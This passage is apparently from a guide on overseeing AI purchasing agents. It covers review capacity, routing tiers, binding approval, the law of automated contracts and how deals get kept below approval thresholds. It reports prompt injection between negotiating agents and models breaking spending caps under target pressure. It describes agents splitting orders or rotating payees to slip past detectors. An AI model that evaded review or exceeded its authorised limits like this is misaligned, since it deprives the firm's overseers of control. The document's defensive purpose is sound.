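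A limit on hours should also account for how the work is divided. The firm's two buyers review for six hours a day. Three buyers reviewing for four hours each would supply the same 60 hours and have time left to negotiate some contracts themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation wears down the skills reviewers need, and asks organisations to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue. It is a position paper and doesn't test a particular rota, but a buyer who hasn't bargained with a supplier for two years will probably find it harder to tell whether the agent got a good price.

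Software can take over some of the reading, and Anthropic's classifier was far better than its testers at spotting dangerous commands. That doesn't show a classifier could spot a bad supply contract, because the danger there may depend on the firm's plans. Anthropic also found that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and said it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

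A more modest use is to mark every departure from the template and add recent prices for the same goods before the buyer reads the contract. If this cut the average review from 45 minutes to 30 without lowering d, the firm could review 96 deals a week at the same load. The negotiating agent should not write this material, because a persuasive summary could mislead the buyer. Similarly, Anthropic removes an agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

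### Consent agendas and the EU Council

Committees are also short of time, and many use a consent agenda. The chair groups routine items, such as minutes and standard renewals, and the members approve them in one vote without discussion. Any member can ask to take an item off the list and discuss it separately.

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member states adopt laws, divides its agenda in this way. Officials and ambassadors negotiate each text first. If they agree, the text normally goes to the ministers as an "A item", which they can approve without debate. Texts that need discussion are "B items". A minister or the European Commission can ask to withdraw an A item, which then comes off the agenda unless the Council decides otherwise.

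Ministers discuss only a minority of the EU Council's business. Officials settle about 85% of it, according to a much-repeated estimate from Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace's book *The Council of Ministers*. *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* (Häge, 2008) argues that ministers play a larger direct part in legislation than such estimates suggest. An estimate for all business can hide this because it counts a technical decision and a major law equally.

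The illustrative firm could use the same method for its most important deals. If several managers have two hours to review 12 deals, each deal gets ten minutes. If a buyer has already examined all 12 and nobody objects to nine of them, the managers can approve those nine as a group and spend 40 minutes on each of the other three. They need the list a few days ahead, with the unusual terms marked, so that they can judge which items to pull from the group.

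The method saves time safely only because officials from every member state have already had a chance to object to a text by the time it becomes an A item. If the firm put 200 unread contracts on a list and a manager approved them all with one signature, people could mistake that signature for a review. The firm would be better off closing the contracts automatically under a standing rule, which would avoid that confusion.

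### Does a budget excuse understaffing?

The firm should report both the $25,000 line, above which its 60 hours of reviewer time cover the deals, and the $10,000 line, above which a review is worth its cost. It should also report the 136 deals a week that fall between the two. If those deals have an average U of $16,000, leaving them unreviewed costs the firm nearly $10,000 a week more than reviewing them would. If the firm reports only the $25,000 line, a critic could fairly say that managers are using the arithmetic to avoid hiring, because they are presenting a line set by the hours they chose to pay for as the result of a careful risk assessment.

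The value of a slot can also justify hiring. A third buyer with 30 hours a week could review 32 more deals a week at the same load. If those deals have an average U of $22,500, the reviews would prevent $8,640 of expected loss. The buyer's wages would be $2,400, including idle time, and the delay and colleagues' time would cost another $1,920, leaving the firm with a net gain of $4,320 a week. Each further buyer would add less because the remaining deals are smaller, so at some point the firm should stop hiring even though some deals are still unread.

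Turan's simulation also supports adding reviewer capacity, at least within its assumptions. When the reviewer could do 10 reviews before tiring, choosing the best share of actions to send to them reduced the dangerous actions that got through from 69% to 56%. Raising the capacity to 50 had a larger effect, reducing them further to 22%.

A firm also has to decide what to do when there are too many deals and no extra buyer to review them. Reid and colleagues say that if the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They don't list letting deals through without the review they need as an option. For deals that must have approval, the illustrative firm should follow this strictly and let them wait, even if a supplier withdraws its offer. For the 136 in between, it could have the agent negotiate fewer deals a week until it hires someone, so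 that the shortage affects the managers who want the deals done quickly.

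## Routing a deal and making the approval step binding

Thresholds and reviewers' time protect the firm only if each deal reaches the right tier before it becomes binding. The firm therefore needs a router to sort draft contracts, and it must stop the agent from accepting a contract before the router has sorted it.

### One contract through the router

Suppose the illustrative firm's agent has negotiated a supply of packaging foam at $1,500 a month for a year. The contract renews once, for another year, unless the firm cancels, which it can do at any time with 60 days' notice. The supplier has added a sentence that makes it the firm's "preferred source" of foam. The agent sends the draft to the router, which works through five steps:

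1. **Terms in.** The router receives the main terms as separate fields, such as the supplier, price, length and notice period, along with any wording that differs from the firm's template. If a field is empty, the draft goes back to the agent.
2. **Hard exclusions.** Code looks for anything that always needs approval, such as uncapped liability or a supplier the firm has never used. It finds nothing here.
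3. **Value and exit.** Code counts both years, which come to $36,000. If someone notices a problem after a month and cancels, the firm pays for three months, or $4,500. With an even chance that anyone notices, the unrecovered loss is $20,250. This is below the $25,000 line that the firm set to match its reviewers' time.
4. **Unclear wording.** A language model reads the added sentence and answers fixed questions, such as whether it limits whom the firm may buy from. "Preferred source" might mean nothing, or it might oblige the firm to offer this supplier every order first. The model answers that it can't tell.
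5. **Tier out.** The router assigns the highest tier that any step calls for, and it treats "can't tell" as a yes. The contract goes to a buyer.

The buyer should see which step sent the contract up, because answering a question about one sentence takes much less time than a full review. Choosing the higher tier when in doubt could still overload the buyers, who have only 64 slots a week. The firm can reduce doubtful cases by learning from each one. For example, if its lawyers settle on an acceptable version of the "preferred source" sentence, code can recognise that version next time, so no one needs to read it.

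### Why the negotiating agent should not choose the tier

Letting the agent choose the tier is risky, even though it has already read the contract. If it misread the notice period while bargaining, it would probably make the same mistake when judging how easily the firm could get out of the deal. An instruction to close deals quickly would also push it towards the tier with no waiting.

The agent has also spent the whole negotiation reading text from the other side. According to NDTV Profit, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one of them an agent used prompt injection to try to get confidential information from another. A supplier could use the same technique to get a contract labelled as routine.

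Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that developers not rely on a language model to classify a request if the model has seen the same untrusted content. Coded rules should make the decision. A model may contribute an opinion, but code has to recheck it.

The foam example follows this advice only partly, since its model reads the supplier's sentence and a hidden instruction could cause it to classify the sentence as harmless. To limit the damage, the firm should let the model raise a deal's tier but never lower it. Code can send any added text longer than, say, 50 words to a person. The template can also state that the firm's standard terms prevail over any added wording that conflicts with them, so that a sentence the model misclassifies can't remove the cap on liability.

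The fields are vulnerable too if a model copies them out of the contract. Having code write the contract from the fields is safer, because a 60-day notice period in the router is then also 60 days in the document both sides sign.

Spending limits also belong in code outside the model, because an agent may not follow an instruction such as "Never accept more than $25,000 without approval." In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A firm can avoid depending on the agent's compliance by giving the agent no means to sign. The agent proposes terms, and separate closing software holds the signing key and uses it only when the router's records show the approval that the deal's tier requires.

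### AWS's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. Developers write these rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and a gateway applies them before the agent can act. AWS wrote this guidance around its own products and gives no figures on how well the tiers work.

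The middle tier, which AWS calls "notify", could be useful for deals that somebody can still cancel. If a short notice to the colleague who uses the foam raised the chance of spotting a problem from 50% to 80%, the unrecovered loss would fall from $20,250 to $10,800. If nobody reads the notices, this tier works the same as automatic closing.

A firm that copied AWS's categories would close almost no deals automatically. AWS's security guidance puts financial transactions and messages to outsiders among the higher-risk operations that need stricter approval, and every deal involves a message to an outsider and most involve money. AWS does allow a reviewer to approve a routine operation once and let later ones through, provided that the permission covers a specific command, resource or set of parameters and that someone can revoke it. A standing rule for deals should be similarly narrow. For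 example, a rule that allows "this foam from this supplier, at up to $1,600 a month, until 31 March" is much safer than one that allows "anything from this supplier".

AWS also recommends a time limit on each approval request. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else, and if nobody responds, the system typically blocks the action. This is the right default for contracts, because otherwise a deal could close without approval while the buyer was on holiday.

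AWS also suggests showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding, but it can also be persuasive, so the buyer should read the contract and the price comparison first.

### Cognizant's coded arbiter

Code can also set the price. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which AI agents look for holidays and talk to travel companies but can't agree a binding price. The buyer's side creates a fixed mandate containing the request and a private spending limit. Each seller's software then submits a sealed bid, and no language model chooses the numbers.

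A coded program called the arbiter compares the buyer's limit with the seller's list price and lowest acceptable price. It takes the lower of the buyer's limit and the list price as the upper bound. If the seller's lowest acceptable price is no higher than that bound, the arbiter sets the price halfway between the two. In Cognizant's example, a package has a list price of $1,050, the seller would accept $910 and the buyer would pay up to $1,000, so the price is ($1,000 + $910)/2, or $955. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no agreement because the seller would not accept less than $910.

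The halfway price comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the price that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

(1,000 − price) × (price − 910)

At $955, each side gains $45, and the product of the gains is 2,025. At $970, the gains are $30 and $60, and the product is 1,800. The midpoint, $955, is the right answer if both sides have equal bargaining power and care only about money.

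The buyer has to approve the arbiter's offer separately before the system puts a hold on the money and confirms the booking.

Cognizant is fairly open about the formula's weaknesses. It ignores quality and cancellation terms, and it doesn't reward honesty. A buyer who gave a false limit of $930 would pay $920 instead of $955, but would lose the deal if the seller's minimum were $940. The price can also reveal what the arbiter was supposed to keep private. A seller whose minimum was $910 and who sees a price of $955 can work out that the upper bound was $1,000. If that is below the list price, it must be the buyer's limit, and the seller can use it next time.

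Splitting the difference on price alone would be a poor way to bargain over the foam contract, where the right to cancel matters as much as the price. The fixed mandate and the separate approval would still be worth copying, though they would make the firm less flexible, because in Cognizant's system any change in what the buyer wants requires a new deal.

### When somebody changes the terms

Negotiations often continue after a review. Suppose the buyer deletes the "preferred source" sentence and approves the rest of the foam contract. In contract law, a reply that changes the terms is generally a counteroffer, so the supplier has to agree again. The supplier accepts the deletion but asks in return that the firm cancel only with the supplier's consent. This new term leaves the price unchanged but raises the unrecovered loss from $20,250 to the full $36,000. If the buyer's earlier approval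 still counted, the firm would sign a contract that nobody at the firm had approved.

Approval should apply to one exact version of the contract. When the buyer approves a draft, software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The closing software computes it again just before signing. If the two codes differ, the approval lapses and the new draft goes through the router. This rule should cover changes made by people as well as by the agent, because a buyer who adds a third year to a two-year contract may take it beyond their own authority.

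Restarting approval every time a delivery date moves by a day would waste reviewers' time. The firm can list a few changes that leave an approval in force, such as a lower price with every other term the same. If it also allows changes within a tolerance, it should compare each new draft with the version a person approved, not with the previous draft. Otherwise the agent could accept five price rises of 2% in a row, each within the tolerance, and end up more than 10% above the approved price.

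The facts behind a deal can change while an unchanged contract waits in the queue. For example, the supplier may become insolvent. The closing software should therefore repeat the checks before it signs, and approvals should expire after a few days.

### When the two sides use different tiers

A $36,000 contract may be routine for the firm but the largest of the year for a foam supplier with six employees, whose owner will want to read it. Neither side's router can determine what approval the other side needs. The contract should become binding only when both sides have given their required approvals, so the deal takes as long as the slower side's approval.

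The firm should avoid committing itself first. If its agent automatically makes a binding offer and the supplier's owner takes four days to reply, she can watch foam prices in the meantime, then accept if they fall or refuse if they rise. The firm can avoid giving her this free option by making its offer expire after a day, or by agreeing at the start that neither side is committed until both have confirmed.

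### Apparent authority: when an internal limit doesn't bind outsiders

The controls described so far operate on the firm's side. If the agent writes "Agreed, we'll take it" in a chat, the supplier may claim there is a contract, even though the closing software never signed anything.

Under agency law, an agent has actual authority to do what its principal has allowed, either expressly or by implication. An article on Mondaq gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to place a regular grocery order every Sunday, which implies some freedom over the details. An agent can also have apparent authority, which depends on what the counterparty reasonably believes based on the principal's behaviour. If the firm's agent has closed 50 orders with the foam supplier and the firm has honoured all of them, the supplier can reasonably assume that the agent may close the 51st. A $25,000 limit inside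 the firm's router doesn't change that belief, because the supplier has never seen the limit. The supplier would have a weaker case if the agent had granted it a ten-year exclusive contract, since firms rarely leave such decisions to software.

Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI. They had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems when the Mondaq article appeared in November 2025.

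The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), rests on a different rule, negligent misrepresentation. A chatbot on the airline's website told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his tickets, and the airline then refused to pay. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract. It also sympathised with a consumer who couldn't know which part of the website was right, and might expect a commercial supplier to do more checking.

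A 2026 dispute came closer to testing whether a chatbot's offer is binding. A BMW dealer in Toronto revoked its chatbot's offer to pay a customer $27,162.79 for a car, but later honoured it, so the dispute ended without a ruling (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*).

A firm may have to pay even if it proves its agent had no authority. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a customer who relied on a chatbot's statement may have other claims. One is estoppel, which can stop a firm from going back on a statement that someone reasonably relied on.

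### Laws on automated contracts

A firm can't escape a contract merely because no person read it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 US states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute. New York has its own law. Under section 14 of the Act, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

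The Act leaves most other questions to ordinary law. Under Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, the applicable substantive law determines the terms of such a contract. Section 14 therefore doesn't settle what happens when an agent exceeds its limit. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for running shoes under $100, but whose agent buys a £250 pair from Britain. It reads the Act as generally making users responsible for what their agents do. The user might seek compensation from the agent's developer, but developers' terms often exclude it. Section 10 offers remedies for some errors, depending partly on whether the parties had agreed on a procedure to catch them, so a firm and its regular suppliers have a reason to agree on human confirmation in advance.

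In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN body for harmonising trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no force until a country enacts it. Like section 14, its article 5 prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's output. If they haven't, the output is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

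Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives that person a limited way to avoid the result. The counterparty can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that, by default, a business still bears the risk of its own system's output.

Article 8 protects the firm more against absurd deals than against ordinary bad ones. If the agent agrees to pay $150,000 a month for foam instead of $1,500, the supplier should realise that something has gone wrong, and article 8 would probably protect the firm. If the agent agrees to $1,700, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the firm would have to honour the contract unless another rule helped it. A firm whose own tests show that its agent sometimes exceeds its limits may also find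 it hard to argue that it could not have expected the agent to do so.

The European rules described earlier are more favourable to the user, but their exception for apparent authority again depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe. Rida adds that the authority is void if the counterparty knew the agent was abusing it. A firm that wants to enforce its agent's limits should therefore tell its suppliers about them.

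### "Subject to approval" and signed statements of authority

The simplest way to make the approval step binding is to include a notice in the agent's first message and in every draft, for example: "This agent can propose terms, but no contract exists until our purchasing system sends a signed confirmation." The closing software can send that confirmation immediately for deals that close automatically and wait for a person's approval on the rest. Suppliers then only have to look for the confirmation and don't need to know the approval thresholds.

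The firm has to act consistently with this sentence. If its warehouse accepts foam before the confirmation goes out, or its staff regularly honour whatever the agent wrote in a chat, a supplier could reasonably conclude that the sentence means little. Under this wording, the supplier isn't bound before the confirmation either, so it may sell to someone else.

Firms that trade regularly can put the limits in a framework contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Each side promises to set up its system to follow the contract's limits. The parties can then agree that an action outside those limits is an "unexpected outcome" and doesn't bind the side whose system took it. In one version, that side remains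 bound unless it objects promptly. A firm that discovers the problem 45 days later is probably too late, so a firm under such a clause should run an automated check of every new contract against the limits each day.

A supplier that has never dealt with the firm may want proof of the agent's authority, which a digitally signed statement could provide. The firm writes down who the agent acts for, what it may buy, up to what amount and until when, then signs the document with a secret key. The supplier uses a matching public key to check that the firm signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In October 2026, NDTV Profit cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was considering signed documents to verify a user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

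Google has announced something similar for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol, which the 2025 Mondaq article describes. A signed "Intent Mandate" records what the user told the agent to buy, and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the particular purchase. The European attestations that Rida describes could do the same job as an Intent Mandate, and a merchant could check them online.

A general statement of this kind can weaken a negotiating agent's position. If the foam supplier reads that the agent may commit the firm to $25,000, it has a reason to aim for a contract of nearly that size. The firm should leave its target price out of any document the supplier will see. It could also wait until it has approved a particular contract and sign a statement for that contract alone, as with a Cart Mandate. The supplier then learns nothing from the statement during the bargaining, and there is less room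 for argument about what the firm approved.

A general statement can also be used for more deals than the firm intended. If the agent shows the same $25,000 authority to ten suppliers, each can verify the signature and sign a contract for the full amount. The firm then owes $250,000, unless the statement sets a total limit across all contracts and each supplier can check how much of it is left.

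## Deals kept below the threshold: splitting, low estimates and later additions

A limit on each contract doesn't limit the total if someone can choose how large each contract is. Suppose the illustrative firm has hired enough buyers to review every deal with an unrecovered loss above $10,000. It needs $27,000 of custom-cut packaging foam, which it can't return or resell, so the unrecovered loss equals the price. A single order would need a buyer's approval.

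The firm's agent could avoid this by placing three orders of $9,000 each, which is splitting. It could instead sign one contract that charges by the sheet and estimate the year's use at $9,500, although the firm used $27,000 of foam last year. Or it could close a contract for $9,000 and then agree to an amendment that adds $18,000.

A rule that adds up a supplier's orders would catch the three small orders. It would miss the low estimate until the bills came in, and it would miss the amendment if the router checked only new contracts. So the firm needs to know which of these tactics it is likely to face. People kept deals below thresholds long before AI agents could negotiate, and researchers have studied how they do it in public purchasing and company takeovers.

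### Measuring bunching in Colombia

Bunching is an excess of cases just below a threshold, compared with a smooth distribution. It can be hard to distinguish from a preference for round numbers, since a budget of exactly $10,000 may have nothing to do with a $10,000 limit. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could separate the two in *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) because Colombia's limits for public purchases change every January.

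The limits depend on the minimum wage and on which of five bands a public body's budget falls into. In 2024 a body in the lowest band could make purchases of up to 36.4 million pesos, roughly $9,000, through a five-day invitation in which the lowest price won. Above 364 million pesos, the default was an open tender. Many purchases between the two limits went through a procedure that had a public notice and an evaluation but shorter deadlines than a tender. In 2025 the limits rose to 39.9 million and 398.6 million pesos.

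The researchers divided the estimated value of each purchase by the limit for that body in that year, so that 1 means exactly at the limit. They counted the purchases in steps of 1% and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps from 5% below the limit to 4% above it. The excess is then

B = Σ (n − ĉ), added up over the last five steps below the limit,

where n is the number of purchases in a step and ĉ is the number the curve predicts. A purchase exactly at the limit counts as below it, because the law allows the simpler procedure for it.

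They applied this to about 512,000 competitive purchases from 2015 to 2026. In table cells with two figures, the first describes the excess purchases and the second describes those just above the limit.

| | Small-purchase limit | Tender limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excess purchases just below the limit | 49,631 | 3,157 |
| Excess as a share of purchases in the last 5% below the limit | 86% | 63% |
| Average number of bidders | 3.09 / 3.32 | 3.52 / 6.97 |
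| Average discount on the estimated value | 7.4% / 9.0% | 4.6% / 8.7% |
| Share won by a regular supplier of that body | 28.7% / 19.3% | 17.5% / 16.8% |

Several checks suggest that the limits cause the bunching. When the researchers deliberately used the previous year's limits instead of the current ones, the excess disappeared. Consulting contracts, which require a competitive process at any price, showed no excess at the tender limit. Some other procedures without a price limit did show a small excess, perhaps because officials find the limit a convenient budget figure. The researchers think this explains about a tenth of the main result. Other ways of fitting the curve give an excess of about 42,000 to 59,000 at the small-purchase limit.

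### What the limits cost, and how officials stayed below them

Nobody can tell from these records which purchases an official manipulated. The researchers estimated what the excess purchases were like by taking the average for all purchases just below a limit and subtracting the part they would expect from ordinary purchases of that size. At the tender limit, the excess purchases had half as many bidders as purchases just above it. The researchers value the difference in discounts at about 84 billion pesos over the period, or roughly $20 million.

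Manipulation itself may not have driven bidders away. Ordinary purchases of the same size had only about 0.2 more bidders than the excess purchases, well within the margin of error. The simpler procedure seems to account for most of the gap, although officials may also have picked purchases that would have attracted few bidders anyway. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers say these comparisons are descriptive. At the small-purchase limit, the number of bidders barely changed, but more contracts went to regular suppliers.

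Low estimates probably explain much of the bunching just below the tender limit. If officials trim purchases to get them below a limit, there should be fewer purchases than expected just above it. The number missing between the tender limit and one and a half times that limit equalled 80% of the excess below it. At the small-purchase limit, the figure was only 31%. The rest of the excess may have come from splitting much larger purchases, or from purchases that would otherwise have used another route, such as a direct award.

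The researchers tested for splitting by checking whether the same body made other purchases in the same product family within 45 days. Small purchases just below the limit were no more likely to have a matching purchase than those far from it. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2%. By this measure, splitting explains little of the excess, but the test would miss a purchase that officials spread over three months or one whose parts they filed under different products.

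Contracts also grew after officials awarded them. Colombian law allows increases of up to half the original value. Of the purchases bunched below the tender limit, 46.2% ended above it. That figure alone doesn't prove the increases were planned, because a contract that starts within 5% of the limit will cross it after almost any sizeable increase. The size of the increases is somewhat better evidence, since about 16% of the bunched contracts grew by the full 50%, compared with 11% of those just above the limit.

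Officials could also change the date of a deal. Colombia bans most direct awards in the four months before a presidential election. In the two weeks before the ban, officials signed about three times as many of these awards as in the same weeks of other years. A firm that announces a lower limit in advance should expect a similar rush of deals just before it takes effect.

### Acquisitions just under a limit

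Executives can keep a deal below an approval threshold by changing its terms. A US buyer can avoid a shareholder vote, as Kraft did in its bid for Cadbury, by issuing new shares equal to less than 20% of its existing ones. If a target costs 25% of the buyer's market value, paying entirely in shares would require a vote. If the buyer instead pays cash worth 6% of its market value and the rest in shares, it issues only 19% and can skip the vote.

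Li, Liu and Wu (2018), in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, examined 5,223 US deals paid for at least partly in shares. They found that deals that also used cash clustered just under the 20% threshold for a shareholder vote. They found no such cluster among all-share deals, where managers had no cash portion to adjust. The companies that avoided a vote had prepared by issuing more shares and paying out less to shareholders than similar companies did in the year before the deal, which left them with more cash.

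The buyers that avoided a vote had announcement returns at least 3 percentage points lower than buyers in all-share deals that needed one, and paid premiums at least 12% higher. For the average buyer in the sample, 3% was worth about $96 million. Managers choose whether to avoid a vote, so part of this gap may reflect the kind of company that does so. But among all-share deals, where managers couldn't control the percentage precisely, returns were 4.3 points higher just above the limit than just below it, which suggests that the vote itself also matters.

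Companies also keep mergers small enough to avoid reporting them to the antitrust authorities. US law requires companies to report mergers above a value threshold that changes every year. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. In the $2.5 million band below it, they counted 176 deals where the neighbouring bands suggested 121, and in the band above it they counted 96 instead of 141. The pattern disappeared when they used the following year's threshold. It was also absent among hotel and property deals, which companies don't have to report at any size.

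Deals just below the limit more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the acquired business performs. An earnout gives the buyer some freedom in deciding what the deal is worth today. The illustrative firm's agent could similarly agree to pay $9,500 for foam plus a bonus of up to $3,000 for on-time delivery. If the router counts only the fixed price, the order closes automatically, so the router should also count the largest bonus the firm might have to pay.

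Catching manipulated deals may not be enough. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) examined mergers below the reporting limit whose size the companies probably had not manipulated. These mergers were still followed by less research spending, fewer patents and weaker competition than reported mergers were. A firm whose small deals often go wrong even without manipulation has probably set its approval threshold too high.

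### How an agent could drift below the line

An official who trims an estimate to fit under a limit presumably knows the limit, but an AI agent could produce the same pattern without planning to. Suppose the illustrative firm tries several versions of the agent's instructions each month and keeps the one that closes deals fastest. One version tends to order six months of foam at a time, for $18,000, and each order waits three days for a buyer to approve it. Another orders three months' worth, for $9,000, and its orders close in ten minutes, so the firm keeps that version. After a few rounds, the agent's orders gather just below the $10,000 limit, although neither its instructions nor its reasoning mentions it.

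This is an inference, and the closest experiments tested something different. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) put eight models in simulated economic roles, including managing a portfolio with a cap on holdings of one asset. Every model refused when a user asked it to exceed the cap. But when the agents were only given a target return, two models broke the cap in more than 90% of their trades, and two others did so in more than 30%.

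In a longer test, Ling and colleagues raised the target return every ten periods. All eight models stayed within the cap for the first ten. The target then exceeded what a permitted trade could earn, and on average the models broke the cap in 87.5% of cases over the next ten periods. When the target stayed the same, they never broke the cap. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) also reports that models under pressure from a performance indicator did things they later judged unethical.

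In both experiments the agents broke an explicit constraint. An agent that places smaller orders breaks no rule, so it may have even less reason to stop, but neither experiment shows how often this would happen. The change in the longer test was sudden, so a problem may not build up slowly enough to be noticed early.

Reading the agent's reasoning would not reveal drift of this kind, but it might reveal deliberate splitting if the firm uses a suitable tool. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested two tools on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". A common security scanner scored it 0, because the scanner is designed to detect attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions. A language model asked to judge it gave it 0.95.

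The firm can remove much of the agent's incentive to keep deals below the approval threshold by excluding time spent waiting for review from its speed score. Hiding the threshold from the agent would help less, because anyone comparing versions of the agent by speed would still favour those that keep deals below it.

The firm can also measure bunching just below the threshold in its own deals. Suppose it expects 130 deals a quarter between $9,500 and $10,000, based on neighbouring price bands, but finds 210. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but suppliers might prefer prices such as $9,999. Moving the threshold to $11,000 for a quarter would help to test this, as the yearly changes did in Colombia. If the cluster moves too, the threshold is probably causing it. The firm should check each department separately, because an average could hide one that often keeps deals below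 the threshold. In Colombia, local governments bunched more than national agencies.

### When several deals count as one

Procurement law usually forbids splitting. US federal rules have long barred officials from breaking up a purchase merely to avoid the requirements for larger ones, so a violation depends on the official's purpose. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive forbids dividing a purchase if that keeps it below the threshold, unless objective reasons justify the division. The European wording suits AI agents better, because if a firm's choice of instructions has gradually produced smaller orders, the question of what the agent intended may have no useful answer.

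A ban still leaves the question of which deals belong together. American tax courts face it when people carry out a sale or merger in stages to reduce their tax. Under what lawyers call the step-transaction doctrine, the courts have developed three tests for treating the stages as one transaction:

- **Binding commitment:** when the parties took the first step, were they already bound to take the later ones?
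- **End result:** did they plan the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction?
- **Mutual interdependence:** would one step have been pointless without the others?

The three foam orders meet the end-result test if the firm's production plan called for $27,000 of foam from the start. They don't meet the binding-commitment test if the firm could have stopped after one order. They also don't meet the interdependence test, because $9,000 of foam is useful on its own. A machine that the firm buys as a frame, a motor and a control unit would meet the interdependence test, even if each part came from a different supplier. Courts don't always agree on which test to use, but a router can combine orders that meet any one of them.

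To apply the end-result test, the router needs a record of what the firm set out to buy. The colleague who asks for the foam can give the request a number before the agent starts bargaining, and the router can then add up all orders with that number. Srivastava and Paul use a similar identifier to tell a duplicate charge from a second purchase of the same thing, since the two can match in amount, service and timing. The agent should not be able to create these numbers, because it could then give each part of a split order a different one.

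### A $25,000 cap per supplier

Some related orders won't share a number, so the firm also needs an aggregation rule that adds related deals together before comparing them with a threshold. These rules commonly cover 12 months. For recurring purchases, the EU directive bases the value on a year's worth of successive contracts. When large acquisitions by London-listed companies still needed a shareholder vote, the listing rules combined deals with the same or connected parties over 12 months.

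The example firm could keep its $10,000 threshold for single orders and add a cap of $25,000 per supplier over any 12 months. The first two foam orders bring the total to $18,000 and close automatically. The third would bring it to $27,000, so it goes to a buyer. The buyer should see all three orders together, because the third looks harmless by itself.

The number of later reviews depends on whether an approval resets the count. Suppose the agent places a $9,000 order every month. If the count never resets, a buyer reviews ten of the first year's twelve orders, which costs $1,200. If each approval resets it to zero, as an identity check does for small online payments in Europe, the buyer reviews only every third order, which costs $480.

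An agent can still get around a cap per supplier by using several suppliers. Srivastava and Paul tested their own company's detectors on synthetic payments by AI agents, with the detectors set to flag no more than about 10% of honest activity. The detectors caught 53% of the cases in which an agent kept a series of payments under its limits, though with only 30 cases this figure could be off by almost 20 percentage points. They caught none of the 27 cases in which the payments rotated among different recipients. The buying firm should therefore also keep a total for each kind of goods and treat companies with the same owner as one supplier.

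### Contracts that grow after signing

Adding up orders doesn't catch a low estimate within a single contract, so the firm can make the estimate a maximum. If the router counted $9,500 for foam bought by the sheet, the contract should cap total orders at $9,500. Orders beyond that need a new approval, so the agent gains little from estimating low.

The router should treat an amendment as a new version of the whole contract. Adding $18,000 to a $9,000 contract then makes a $27,000 deal, which needs a buyer's approval. EU law lets public bodies make small changes without a new procurement procedure, broadly up to 10% of the original value for goods and services, and successive changes count together toward that limit. The firm could allow the same 10% as long as the new total stays under its review threshold. A $9,000 contract could then grow to $9,900 without review, but a $9,500 contract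 would need review to grow to $10,450.

Reviewing an amendment protects the firm less than reviewing the original deal would have. By then the firm may have set up its packing line for this supplier's foam, so refusing the addition would stop production. The supplier knows this, so it has less reason to offer a good price.

Allowing larger increases without review would weaken the threshold. If contracts could grow by half, as in Colombia, a deal that closed automatically at just under $10,000 could grow to almost $15,000 without review. To make sure a person sees every deal that could end above $10,000, the firm would have to review everything above $6,667.

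### Reviewing orders at random

Someone who knows the rules can often get around them, perhaps by using a supplier that the router doesn't recognise as related. Random review helps because nobody can arrange an order to avoid it. If the firm reviews 10% of orders at random, it has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of reviewing at least one in a series of twelve, but only a 27% chance for a series of three. Random review is therefore much better at detecting repeated splitting than a single split.

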